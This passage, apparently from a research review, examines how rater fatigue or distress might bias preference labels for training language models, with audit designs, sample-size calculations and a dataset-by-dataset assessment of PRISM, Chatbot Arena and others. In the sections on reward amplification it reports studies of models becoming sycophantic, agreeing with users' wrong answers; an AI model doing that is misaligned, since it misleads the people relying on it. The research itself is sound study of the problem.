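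A random order also lets researchers test whether one item affects the judgement of later ones. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* tested whether seeing a glaring example of the writing habit under study made annotators more likely to call the next five passages annoying. One annotator called 9% of passages annoying after a glaring example and 11% otherwise. For the other annotator, the rates were 5% and 9%. With only six glaring examples, the test could have missed a fairly large effect.

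A proper test of exposure would randomly assign some raters to a block of sensitive prompts, such as messages about self-harm or abuse, and others to equally long and careful work on harmless material. Both groups would then judge the same pairs of responses. A difference in their choices beyond chance would come from what they had read, which analysis of existing logs cannot establish as clearly.

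Such an experiment could hurt people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing raters under neutral and stressful conditions, but note that this requires ethical review because it could retraumatise participants. A careful version would use only prompts the project has to label anyway, so the experiment would change who reads them and when, but not add to the total number read. Raters would have to agree in advance, the blocks would have a fixed limit, and anyone could stop without losing pay.

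These protections make the results harder to interpret. Suppose exposure shifts the choices of one rater in five by 15 percentage points and has no effect on the rest. The true average effect is 3 points, but if the sensitive fifth decline to take part or leave halfway, the experiment will show no effect. The project should report how many people left each group, and ask those who stop early whether they would still judge the final pairs. A single block also can't reproduce months of exposure, and nobody should try to. Any difference could come from a change in raters' standards rather than distress, so the project should ask raters how they feel before and after the block.

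### A language model as the comparison rater

A language model doesn't get tired or upset, so a developer could have one fixed model judge every pair that the humans judge. If the humans' choice rate for warm responses rises from 50% to 60% and the model's rises from 52% to 59%, a change in the responses could account for 7 of the 10 points. The other 3 would have to come from the people or their instructions.

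This subtraction assumes that the model's biases affect old and new responses equally. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, September 2026) gives reasons for caution. The study used seven language models to label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with 12 versions of the task and three runs of each version.

The models gave mostly the same labels when nothing changed, with a median kappa of 0.91, though Llama 3.1 8B was much less consistent. When only the task design changed, median kappa fell to 0.76. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was even lower, at 0.54. Showing a model six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the share it called offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average, and asking it to state its confidence raised the share by 2.3 points. The choice of model mattered even more: GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate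 speech, and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

People and models can also react to the same change in opposite ways. Asking about offensive language and hate speech together, instead of separately, lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7. If a project made that change for both halfway through, the gap between them would move by almost 9 points even if the raters' state stayed the same. Keeping the original format for the model wouldn't solve this, because the people's share would still fall by 6 points. A comparison model can therefore help account only for changes in the responses being rated, not changes in the questions.

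Reiter and colleagues suggest that comparisons over time may be safer when the instrument stays fixed, provided its effect is the same in every period. For preference data, this means using one unchanged prompt, one pair at a time, and a saved copy of the model, because a company can alter an online model without changing its name. The comparison model should also judge the anchor items, because if its answers to them change, it isn't fixed. The study covered labels for tweets, so these effects may differ in size for choices between responses.

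The comparison model may also have learned from biased preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that a model used as a judge can pass its emotional style on to the models trained on its labels. A fixed bias of this kind wouldn't hide new drift among human raters, but it would make the model a poor measure of what unstrained people prefer. Using two unrelated models would show how much the result depends on the choice of judge.

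In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) used a model more narrowly, to find people who had misread their task. Students had matched phrases in car adverts to a list of each car's features. The team checked that a Gemini model agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other (kappa 0.68 and 0.64), then compared all 44 annotator identities with the model. They had planned to flag identities that agreed poorly with both the model and other people, but this rule flagged nobody because too few items had labels from two people. After reading all 30 affected records and confirming the mistakes, they removed two identities that had agreed especially badly with the model.

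Having a person check the records is a sensible precaution, but it works because the errors are obvious, such as a power socket labelled as an alarm. It's much harder to confirm that someone's preference for a comforting answer is a mistake. Disagreement between a rater and a model is therefore a reason to run anchor items or a random break, not to delete labels.

### Patterns, rivals and deciding tests

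The table matches each pattern with the test most likely to separate rater state from its main rival.

| Pattern in the labels | Rater state explanation | Main rival | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the better response less often late in a session | Tiredness lowers discrimination | Harder pairs come later | The same anchor pairs, early for some raters and late for others |
| Warm responses win more often late in a session | Strain changes taste | Settling in, or the influence of earlier items | A random order for each rater, with random breaks |
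| Many raters change on the same date | Shared strain | A new guide or new staff | A staged introduction of the guide, comparing each rater with their own earlier labels |
| Near-ties become more common over months | Long-term fatigue | Better models produce closer pairs | Current raters judge old pairs mixed in with new ones |
| Longer-serving raters favour warmth | Accumulated strain | Earlier recruits were different, or different people stayed | Random start dates, with a record of who left |
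| Warm responses win more often after many sensitive prompts | Distress from the material | More serious prompts arrive in clusters | Random blocks of sensitive or harmless prompts, followed by the same pairs |
| Raters judge differently after safety work | Distress carries over | Habits from the earlier job, or different people chose it | Random assignment to safety work or equally strict harmless work, with mood ratings |

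Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would consider their hypothesis weaker if labels were stable, if drift disappeared under controls, or if an analyst could identify individual raters and found no drift within sessions. They would consider it stronger if drift survived the controls and followed recent exposure.

These tests are reasonable, but each has a gap. Stable labels count against the hypothesis only if the dataset was big enough to reveal a shift large enough to matter. A lack of drift within sessions counts against direct exposure but hardly against carryover. Controls can also remove drift caused by strain if the strain began on the same day as a rule change, as with the guide that doubled everyone's work. Before counting the disappearance of drift against the hypothesis, an analyst should check whether hours, pay, time limits or material changed along with the rules.

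Developers often test a reward model by how well it predicts labels held back from training, but this test can't weaken the hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same strained raters produced those labels, a reward model that has learned their bias will score well.

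## How large a drift would matter, and how much data would reveal it?

A shift of 3 percentage points in preference labels is hard to detect, but training can turn it into a much larger change in what a language model writes. The size of that change depends on the training settings and on how similar the responses are in other ways.

### From 3 points to a changed model

Take two responses that raters in their normal state choose equally often, one of them warmer. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, a 15-point shift in 20% of the labels raises the warmer response's average from 50% to 53%. To match it, the reward model has to score the warmer response slightly higher:

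$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.53}{0.47} - \ln\frac{0.50}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

When developers train the language model on these scores, with the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal solution, as Liu and colleagues show, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, an extra 0.12 in the score multiplies the odds of the warmer response by $e^{0.12/0.1} \approx 3.3$. A model that would otherwise have given the two responses equally often now gives the warmer one 77% of the time. Direct preference optimisation has the same ideal solution.

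Raising the odds in the labels to the tenth power gives the same number, since $1/\lambda$ is 10 and $(53/47)^{10} \approx 3.3$. This also amplifies real differences in quality. If raters prefer one response 80% of the time, the ideal model favours it by $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. A bias that cut the 80% to 77% would still leave odds of about 180,000 to one. At the ideal optimum, a small bias therefore matters mainly when responses are nearly tied. It could still affect tone, because two equally correct answers often differ in warmth.

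The factor of 3.3 depends on several assumptions:

- The 20% and the 15 points are invented.
- The pair starts out even. A rise from 90% to 93% would change the score difference by 0.39 instead of 0.12.
- The reward model fits this pair exactly, although in practice it has to fit many pairs at once.
- Training reaches the ideal optimum, with the same starting model and penalty as it would have had without the bias.
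- The penalty is 0.1 on the reward model's own scale. At 0.04 the factor would be 20. Doubling every score would have the same effect as halving the penalty.

### Why a real system may show less, or more

A model's share of warm responses changes less if it starts low. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the change in the share of responses with a feature is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times a term for how strongly the scores favour that feature, where $p$ is the starting share. If 1% of responses would otherwise have been warm, multiplying the odds by 3.3 raises the share only to about 3%.

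Training may also stop well short of the optimum. A weaker form of optimization is to generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Suppose that, on average, half of 16 candidates are warm, and that scores vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 1. If warm responses score 0.12 higher, the winner is warm about 55% of the time, rather than 77%. Later training stages and instructions added to the finished model may weaken the effect further.

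Even the direction in which training will move a model can be hard to predict from a win rate. Suppose warm responses win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because they leave out urgent medical advice. They win 54% overall, yet an exact Bradley-Terry fit gives them a slightly lower average score, because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the narrow wins in the other nine. By Shapira and colleagues' analysis, light training would make the model less warm.

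The same preference labels can change a model a lot or a little, depending on the training settings. In WebGPT, a dataset of human choices between answers to open questions, people preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Some of this preference was probably reasonable, since longer answers can be more informative. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a small language model. The language model's average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they tripled the penalty for moving away from the original model, from 0.04 to 0.12, answers averaged only 120 tokens.

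The reward model may have relied on length because it was an easy cue. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most of the pairs, and that its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even when they were wrong. A few easy examples can therefore have a large influence. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added pairs that always favoured a list to a dataset of 71,600 comparisons. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%. This is close to a worst case, because the added pairs differed only in formatting and the researchers had removed other examples containing lists, so nothing contradicted the new pattern. Bias from rater state would be slight and spread over many comparisons whose answers also differ in other ways.

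Reward models don't always exaggerate what people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of responses rewritten to differ mainly in one feature. The reward models chose vague or jargon-filled responses much more often than people did, but chose sycophantic ones about as often. Sycophancy is the closest of these features to emotional validation, so this is some evidence against assuming that reward models greatly amplify a preference for validation.

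Shapira and colleagues tested how reward scores affect behaviour, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The bias in the scores therefore predicted whether agreement would rise or fall, whatever had caused the bias.

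Correcting a bias later can cause new problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing one bias can push training towards another. It also cites work in which balancing the data by length reduced accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

### Does the bias average out?

A few strained raters would hardly matter in a large dataset if their errors were independent and centred on zero. If their errors lean in one direction, however, they shift the average, and adding more labels of the same kind doesn't remove the shift. With 100 independent labels, chance typically moves the average by about 5 points, which would hide a 3-point shift. With 10,000 labels, chance typically moves it by only about 0.5 points, but the shift is still 3 points.

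Shifts in opposite directions can cancel. If strain makes a tenth of the labels 15 points more favourable to warmth and desensitisation makes another tenth 15 points less favourable, the overall average stays at 50%. But the shifts cancel within each topic only if both groups of labels cover the same mix of prompts. If one group mostly covers messages about grief and the other mostly covers medical questions, each topic remains biased even though the overall average looks normal.

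Loss of attention doesn't average out either, but it does less damage because raters still usually choose the better response. If raters' discrimination halves for a fifth of the labels, an 80% preference falls only to about 77%.

Correlation between raters leaves the average shift at 3 points but makes it harder to measure. The design effect, $D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$, shows by how much, where $n$ is the number of raters in each group, each giving one label, and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 raters give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

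| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective number of raters | Typical error in a 50% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 334 | 2.7 points |
| 0.1 | 20.9 | 48 | 7.2 points |
| 0.2 | 40.8 | 25 | 10.1 points |

Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge. Values from other fields vary widely. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites one review in which the median across 1,039 primary care variables was 0.01, and another in which 44% of the values from surgical trials were above 0.05. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values in education between 0 and 0.20.

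The shift in the example would produce a correlation far below 0.1. If whole groups shift together and a fifth of them are affected at any time, the variance between groups is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.15^2 = 0.0036$. The total variance of a label is about 0.25, so the correlation is about 0.014, and the 1,000 raters would be worth about 260 independent ones. Rater state alone would produce a correlation of 0.1 only if the shift were about 40 points. A correlation that high would more likely come from things colleagues share all the time, such as training, language or a supervisor's reading of the rules.

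### How many labels would an audit need?

Suppose an analyst compares a group of labels unaffected by strain with a group that has the 3-point shift. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of independent labels needed in each group:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

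Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two choice rates. The usual settings are a 5% chance of a false alarm ($z_{1-\alpha/2} = 1.96$) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference ($z_{1-\beta} = 0.84$), known as 80% power. With these settings, telling 53% from 50% takes about 4,350 labels in each group.

The table compares this with the effect of the same shift on an ideally trained model, again with a penalty of 0.1.

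| Choice rate for the warmer response | Factor on the model's odds | Model's share of warmer responses, if otherwise 50% | Labels needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 60% | 39,200 |
| 53% | 3.3 | 77% | 4,350 |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% | 1,560 |
| 60% | 58 | 98% | 385 |

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. A 1-point shift could therefore noticeably change an ideally trained model and still be too small to detect without a very large audit.

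Good records of raters' states greatly reduce the number of labels needed to detect a shift. The overall shift is only 3 points because the affected labels are mixed with normal ones. If the analyst knew exactly which labels came from strained raters, the difference would be the full 15 points, and 167 labels in each group would be enough. Recording time on task can give part of this advantage. If all the affected labels came in the second half of sessions, 40% of the late labels would be shifted and none of the early ones. The difference would then be 6 points, and detecting it would take about 1,080 labels in each half.

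Clustering raises the requirement steeply when different teams provide the two groups. With 200 labels per team and a within-team correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 4,350 labels to about 91,000 in each group. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, show that each group also needs more than $n\rho$ clusters, where $n$ is the number of independent observations required and $\rho$ is the correlation. Here that means more than 435 teams per group. With only five teams in each, no number of labels could reliably reveal a shift smaller than about 26 points. At a correlation of 0.01, the limit would be about 9 points.

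Comparing early and late labels from the same raters largely avoids this problem, because each person's usual taste cancels out. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derive a more general design effect:

$$D = 1 + (S-1)\rho$$

$S$ measures how unevenly the two conditions are spread across clusters. When each cluster provides only one condition, $S$ is about the size of a cluster, which gives the usual formula for $D$. When every cluster is split in the same proportion, $S$ is zero and $D$ becomes $1-\rho$. If each rater is a cluster with equal numbers of early and late labels, a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ reduces the requirement from 4,350 to about 3,900 labels in each half.

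That assumes everyone drifts by the same amount. Suppose instead that one rater in five shifts by 15 points late in the session and the others don't change. The average shift is still 3 points, but its standard deviation between raters is 6. An audit would then need at least 32 raters, however many labels each one gave. With 100 early and 100 late labels per rater, it would need about 75 raters, or 15,000 labels in total. Spreading the work over more raters would reduce that total. With 20 early and 20 late labels each, the audit would need about 250 raters but only 10,000 labels. If whole teams drift together, the number of teams matters too.

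Testing many topics for drift makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real drift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Naqvi and colleagues recommend a stricter level for multiple comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. With 20 topics, each test then needs about 8,300 labels in each group, which makes roughly 330,000 in total.

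Choosing one comparison in advance, such as whether drift is larger on distress prompts than on neutral ones, requires fewer labels. Detecting a 3-point difference in drift takes about 8,700 early and 8,700 late labels for each kind of prompt, or about 35,000 in total. But if distress prompts make up only a tenth of a dataset, the dataset would need about 174,000 labels to contain enough of them.

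### Why held-out labels can't reveal a shared bias

Held-out labels can make a biased reward model look better than an accurate one if they come from the same strained raters who produced the training labels. Suppose rested raters choose the warmer of two responses 48% of the time, and strain among some raters raises the average to 51%. A reward model that prefers the warmer response will agree with 51% of the held-out labels, while one that prefers the less warm response, as most rested raters do, will agree with 49%. More labels from these raters would only make the biased model's lead more certain. Labels from different raters wouldn't help if those raters worked under the same strain.

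A general benchmark can also fail to reveal a bias. When two responses differed only in formatting, one of Zhang and colleagues' reward models preferred the one with bold text 89% of the time and the one with a list 92.5% of the time. Correcting the training brought both figures close to 50%. Yet the two versions of the model scored 98.3% and 97.2% on the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The researchers had removed the test pairs in which only one response had the formatting, so the bias could have little effect on the scores.

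A better check uses pairs that isolate the suspected feature, with new labels from people who aren't under the same strain. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs are a good model, but only 100 pairs per feature had human judgements, which is enough to find a gap of 20 or 30 points but not one of 3. New raters may also have different tastes, so the cleanest comparison would have the original raters judge the pairs again after a proper rest. Mixing in pairs they haven't seen would mean fewer of them repeat an answer they remember.

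## Which existing datasets could be tested, and how?

None of the main public preference datasets is well suited to testing for all three kinds of drift. A few identify raters and record times, so an analyst can follow one person's choices through a session. Others can show only that the labels changed, or that raters judge some topics differently from others, which they would do even when not under strain.

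### What the datasets record

The table covers eight datasets. In HelpSteer2, from Nvidia, several people judged each pair of responses. Volunteers wrote and ranked the messages in OpenAssistant. Two releases come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Community Alignment is the five-country dataset whose raters followed their own views. A dash means that the field isn't listed in the dataset's description.

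| Dataset | Rater identifier | Time and order | Topic | Model that wrote each response | Repeated items | What it could test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Yes | End time and length of each conversation | Three conversation types | Yes | Only by chance | Drift over about an hour; topic differences |
| MultiPref | Yes | Time per judgement | — | — | Four judgements per pair | Drift within sessions, if the labels have dates |
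| HelpSteer2 | No | — | — | — | Several judgements per pair | Fixed topic differences |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | No | No | Two subsets | No | — | Fixed topic differences |
| OpenAssistant | For authors, not rankers | Date of each message | — | — | — | Fixed topic differences |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Yes | Timestamp | Language and toxicity tags | Yes | — | All three signs, roughly, among repeat visitors |
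| Arena 140K, 2025 | For conversations, not people | Place of each vote in its conversation | Category tags | Yes | Almost none | Topic differences across all voters |
| Community Alignment | Yes | Two collection waves | Prompts, many prepared in advance | One model throughout | At least 10 raters for some items | Calendar drift between waves; topic differences |

Anthropic's data is the least useful for an audit. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as prompts, pairs of responses and crowd workers' choices. OpenAssistant has dates, but it merges the volunteers' rankings of competing replies into a single ranking, so you can't tell which volunteer preferred which reply.

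MultiPref has much more data per person, about 184 labels on average. Since several people judged every pair, an analyst could check whether a rater agrees less with the others late in a session. If the late pairs were just harder, the others would disagree among themselves on those pairs too. This check needs the date and time of each label, because how long a judgement took doesn't show when in the session it came. The analyst should also keep each annotator's labels together. *ResponseRank* warns that sampling labels at random can leave very few from any one person.

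The 2023 Chatbot Arena release has 33,000 votes from April to June 2023. According to LMSYS (2023), the group that ran the site, each vote comes with an anonymised user ID, a timestamp and both models' names, which is enough to reconstruct a repeat visitor's sessions. Automatic toxicity tags could be used to measure recent exposure to toxic content. But visitors write their own prompts, so a run of toxic ones may come from somebody who is testing the models' limits and isn't distressed.

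The 2025 release has a field called "evaluation order" that counts votes within a single conversation, which an analyst could easily mistake for time on task. About 70% of votes are the first in their conversation. After each vote, the site reveals the two models' names, and two new models continue from the winning response. When LMArena (2025), the site's later operator, included later votes, Gemini models scored lower and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher. Voter fatigue could conceivably cause both changes, but the text the models had to continue is a better explanation for Gemini's, because Gemini models' scores fell less when the previous winning response had also come from a Gemini model.

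Topic tags can drift too. The share of prompts that LMArena tagged as "instruction following" dropped, largely because it switched to a stricter language model for tagging. An auditor should retag all the prompts with one fixed model. LMArena also found that the influence of style on votes was fairly stable over time. This is weak evidence against a shared change in taste for things like length and formatting, because the voters may have changed. The release has few natural anchor items because prompts almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*. LMArena, now called Arena, has also published its past leaderboards, but these don't contain individual votes.

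Community Alignment is the best of these for calendar drift. Its 3,603 raters had about 25 conversations each. The data was collected in two waves, and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all the responses, so a newer model can't explain a change between the waves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 69% of the conversations began with a prompt prepared in advance, and that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. Any sets that appeared in both waves could serve as anchor items. If some raters took part in both, an analyst could also compare each rater's judgments across the waves. The published fields don't include dates or the order of a rater's conversations, so an analyst can't use them to measure drift within a session.

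### An audit of PRISM

PRISM is the best documented of the datasets that let an analyst follow individuals. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,500 people online, of whom 1,396 held 8,011 conversations with language models. That is about six conversations each, lasting 9.3 minutes on average. The data come from the period between 22 November and 22 December 2023.

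A rater starts a conversation by choosing its type (unguided, about the rater's values, or about something controversial) and writing a prompt. Up to four models respond. The rater scores each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which records a number from 1 to 100 that the rater doesn't see. The top-rated model then continues the conversation, giving two responses at each turn.

Raters had no guidelines on what counts as a good response, so a change in guidelines can't explain drift. The software chose the opening models at random, so better models shouldn't be more common late in a rater's session.

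An audit could go as follows:

1. Put each rater's conversations in order, using the recorded end times. Number them before removing any. Kirk and colleagues provide a balanced subset with equal numbers of each conversation type, and someone who numbered only those conversations could turn a rater's fifth into their third.
2. Divide the conversations into sessions. Subtracting a conversation's length from its end time gives its approximate start. Raters filled in a feedback page after each conversation, so gaps of several minutes are normal. A gap of more than 30 minutes could count as a break, and the analyst should repeat the audit with 15 and 60 minutes. A conversation that lasted for hours probably has a break in the middle.
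3. Choose one main outcome before looking at the scores. For a change in taste, this could be the average score of the two warmer responses minus the average score of the two cooler ones. If the warmer pair scored 80 and 70 and the cooler pair 60 and 50, the outcome is 20. It would still be 20 if a generous mood had added 10 to every score. Only opening turns should count, because both responses in a later turn come from the same model and are more alike.
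4. Compare each session's later conversations with its earlier ones.
5. Add controls for topic and model. Kirk and colleagues sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, and every response has its model's name.
6. Shuffle the order and repeat the analysis several thousand times. If many shuffled versions have a trend as steep as the real one, the real one could easily be chance.

The fourth and fifth steps fit into one regression, a simpler relative of the one described earlier:

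$$y_{rc} = \mu_r + a\,\tau_{rc} + g_k + \theta\,\Delta m_{rc} + \text{noise}$$

Here $y_{rc}$ is the outcome for rater $r$ in conversation $c$, and $\mu_r$ is that rater's baseline (or a separate baseline for each session, if the rater had several sessions). $\tau_{rc}$ is the number of conversations the rater had already finished in the session, and $g_k$ is the usual outcome for topic $k$ and the conversation type. $\Delta m_{rc}$ is the difference between the average scores that other raters gave to the models behind the warmer and cooler responses. The coefficient of interest is $a$, the change in taste per conversation.

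The shuffle should only swap conversations of the same type. Raters were supposed to complete two of each of the three types, which gives $2^3 = 8$ possible orders per person. If many people left controversial subjects until last, the real order would differ from orders shuffled across types for a reason unrelated to tiredness. A useful check is to add an artificial drift of, say, 5 points to the data and see whether the analysis finds it.

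Conversation length and feedback length are measures of effort that could help with interpretation. Raters had to continue each conversation for at least two turns, and most wrote a few sentences of feedback afterwards (29 words on average). If raters write less and stop sooner as the session goes on, but their preference for warmth holds steady, they are probably losing interest without biasing the labels on warmth.

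PRISM also contains a natural experiment. Attackers flooded the website with traffic on 28 November and 1 December 2023, interrupting people's sessions, and most returned hours or days later. Because these raters didn't choose their breaks, they are somewhat like raters randomly assigned to rest. An analyst could compare the scores in their next conversations with those of uninterrupted raters at the same point in the task, relative to each person's earlier scores. The comparison would be imperfect, since some people never returned and others may have come back annoyed.

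### What PRISM would leave unclear

The largest problem is that the sessions are so short. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, including a survey, and a rater's last three conversations came only about half an hour after the first three. Scores in PRISM have a standard deviation of 29.3 points. If the scores within a turn varied independently, the outcome would have the same standard deviation, and comparing 4,000 early conversations with 4,000 late ones would reliably detect a change of about

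$$2.8 \times 29.3 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{4000}} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

A steady drift of 1.8 points in half an hour would add up to nearly 15 points over a four-hour shift, so a slower drift could matter in a full-time workforce and still be too small to detect here. A flat result would therefore be evidence against rapid changes in taste, but very little evidence about what happens in the sixth hour of a working day.

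A positive result would be ambiguous too, because raters wrote their own prompts. Someone might begin by asking for a recipe and, once comfortable, ask about a divorce. Warm responses would then do better later in the session because they suit the topic. Controlling for topic helps, but if tired raters choose easier subjects, the control also removes part of the effect of fatigue. With only six positions per rater, it would be hard to distinguish fatigue from getting used to the task.

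In PRISM, the top score also determines which model the rater talks to next. Kirk and colleagues can't rule out that some people deliberately picked a "bad" model because it was more fun to talk to. Bored raters might do this more often. That would be a real effect of rater state on the labels, but it might not occur in an ordinary preference task, where the choice has no consequences for the rater.

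PRISM is poorly suited to testing calendar drift. Most raters probably finished in a day, so comparing November with December mostly compares different people. The team recruited through separate studies for different countries, and if these opened on different dates, an apparent drift over the month could come from a change in the mix of countries. Topics also changed with the calendar, since some raters wanted to talk about Christmas.

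It's also a poor test of distress. An automatic filter flagged only 0.06% of the text as harmful, or about 64 of 106,554 pieces. The filter may have missed some, and a conversation about abortion or war can upset someone without triggering a filter, but few raters would have had the heavy exposure that the 2026 hypothesis is about. Kirk and colleagues also asked the models for responses of 50 words or fewer. The responses averaged 89 words, which still leaves little room for the long emotional mirroring that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour.

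PRISM is still worth auditing because the data are free and the analysis would show whether the procedure works before anyone tries it on a company's private logs.

### Working without rater identifiers

If a dataset has dates but no rater identifiers, an analyst can still track over time how often warm or short responses win, separately for each topic and model. This can reveal that labels changed, and a sudden change may match a known event. But the analyst can't tell whether the same raters changed their choices or different raters took over.

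Where several people judged each pair, as in HelpSteer2, analysts can measure how much the raters disagree on different topics and use this to estimate ordinary noise when planning a larger audit. Researchers could also reuse old pairs in a new experiment, for example by showing a few hundred pairs from Anthropic's data to new raters at random points in their sessions and recording everything the original release left out.

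HelpSteer2 has no annotator identifiers, so Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) invented them in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Each pair comes with a numbered list of judgements, and they treated each position in the list, from 0 to 5, as if it were one annotator. They then estimated how reliable each "annotator" was and gave more weight to pairs on which the reliable ones agreed. Models trained this way did better on most of the paper's tests.

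Huang and colleagues say that these stand-ins don't recover anyone's identity, and their method doesn't need them to. Giving less weight to judgements from noisier places in the list can help no matter who made them. The estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but places can differ in reliability without belonging to different people. If a project asks for a fourth opinion only when the first three conflict, for instance, the fourth place will contain mostly disputed pairs.

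A claim about one person's drift needs labels from the same person at two times, and position in a list can't provide that. Suppose one rater picks the warmer response 80% of the time and another 20%, and neither ever changes. If they fill the first position equally often at the start of a project, the labels there favor warmth 50% of the time. If the 80% rater later fills it 70% of the time, the figure rises to 62%, which looks like one annotator drifting. Real drift can also disappear because each person's labels are scattered across several positions.

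Row numbers are a poor substitute for dates because publishers often shuffle or sort their files. Conversation numbers might follow the order of collection, but an analyst would need to confirm this with the publisher.

Huang and colleagues' method couldn't find drift even with real annotator identifiers, because it gives each annotator a single reliability score for the whole dataset. They also ran it on MultiPref, which has real identifiers, and the lowest scores mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs. An audit that estimated a separate drift for each PRISM rater from six conversations would also have too little data per person, and most of the large changes it found would be noise.

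### What a data collector should record

Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs if researchers are to check whether its labels reflect real preferences: items repeated across sessions, equivalent items in different words, randomised presentation, and data about the annotators. An audit of rater state needs some of the same things, plus better records of time. The essential fields are:

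- a pseudonymous rater identifier that stays the same for the whole project
- the times at which the rater opened and submitted each item
- the assigned order, including items the rater skipped or passed to a supervisor
- the side of the screen on which each response appeared
- the versions of the response model and the rating guide
- a mark for sensitive prompts and another for anchor items
- the kind of work the rater did before the session, in broad categories such as "safety labelling" or "coding"

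Most of this costs almost nothing, because labelling software has to handle it anyway. Anchor items are the main extra expense. The screen position of each response is easy to lose. PRISM numbers the responses in each turn, but the numbers are random and don't match the positions the rater saw, so nobody can use them to check whether raters favoured one side of the screen.

Releasing the records is harder than keeping them because participants could be identified. PRISM's conversations cover religion, abortion, disputes at work and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced people's identifiers, checked for personal details and banned attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains. Exact times add to that risk because the 8,011 conversations have 7,820 different end times. Someone who knew when an acquaintance finished one conversation could probably find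 it, then use the identifier to find the person's other conversations and survey answers.

Full-time raters' logs could reveal night shifts, a second job, religious holidays or a period of illness. An employer could also use a fatigue audit to find and drop the people who tire fastest, which would give raters a good reason to hide that they are struggling.

A publisher can reduce these risks by releasing less precise times. Minutes since the start of the session are enough to test for drift with time on task, and week numbers are enough to test for slow calendar drift. But Bing's analysts needed the actual dates to connect a sudden drop in scores to the start of a festival. For questions like that, the publisher could give outside researchers supervised access to the full logs, or run an analysis the researchers specify in advance and publish only the totals.
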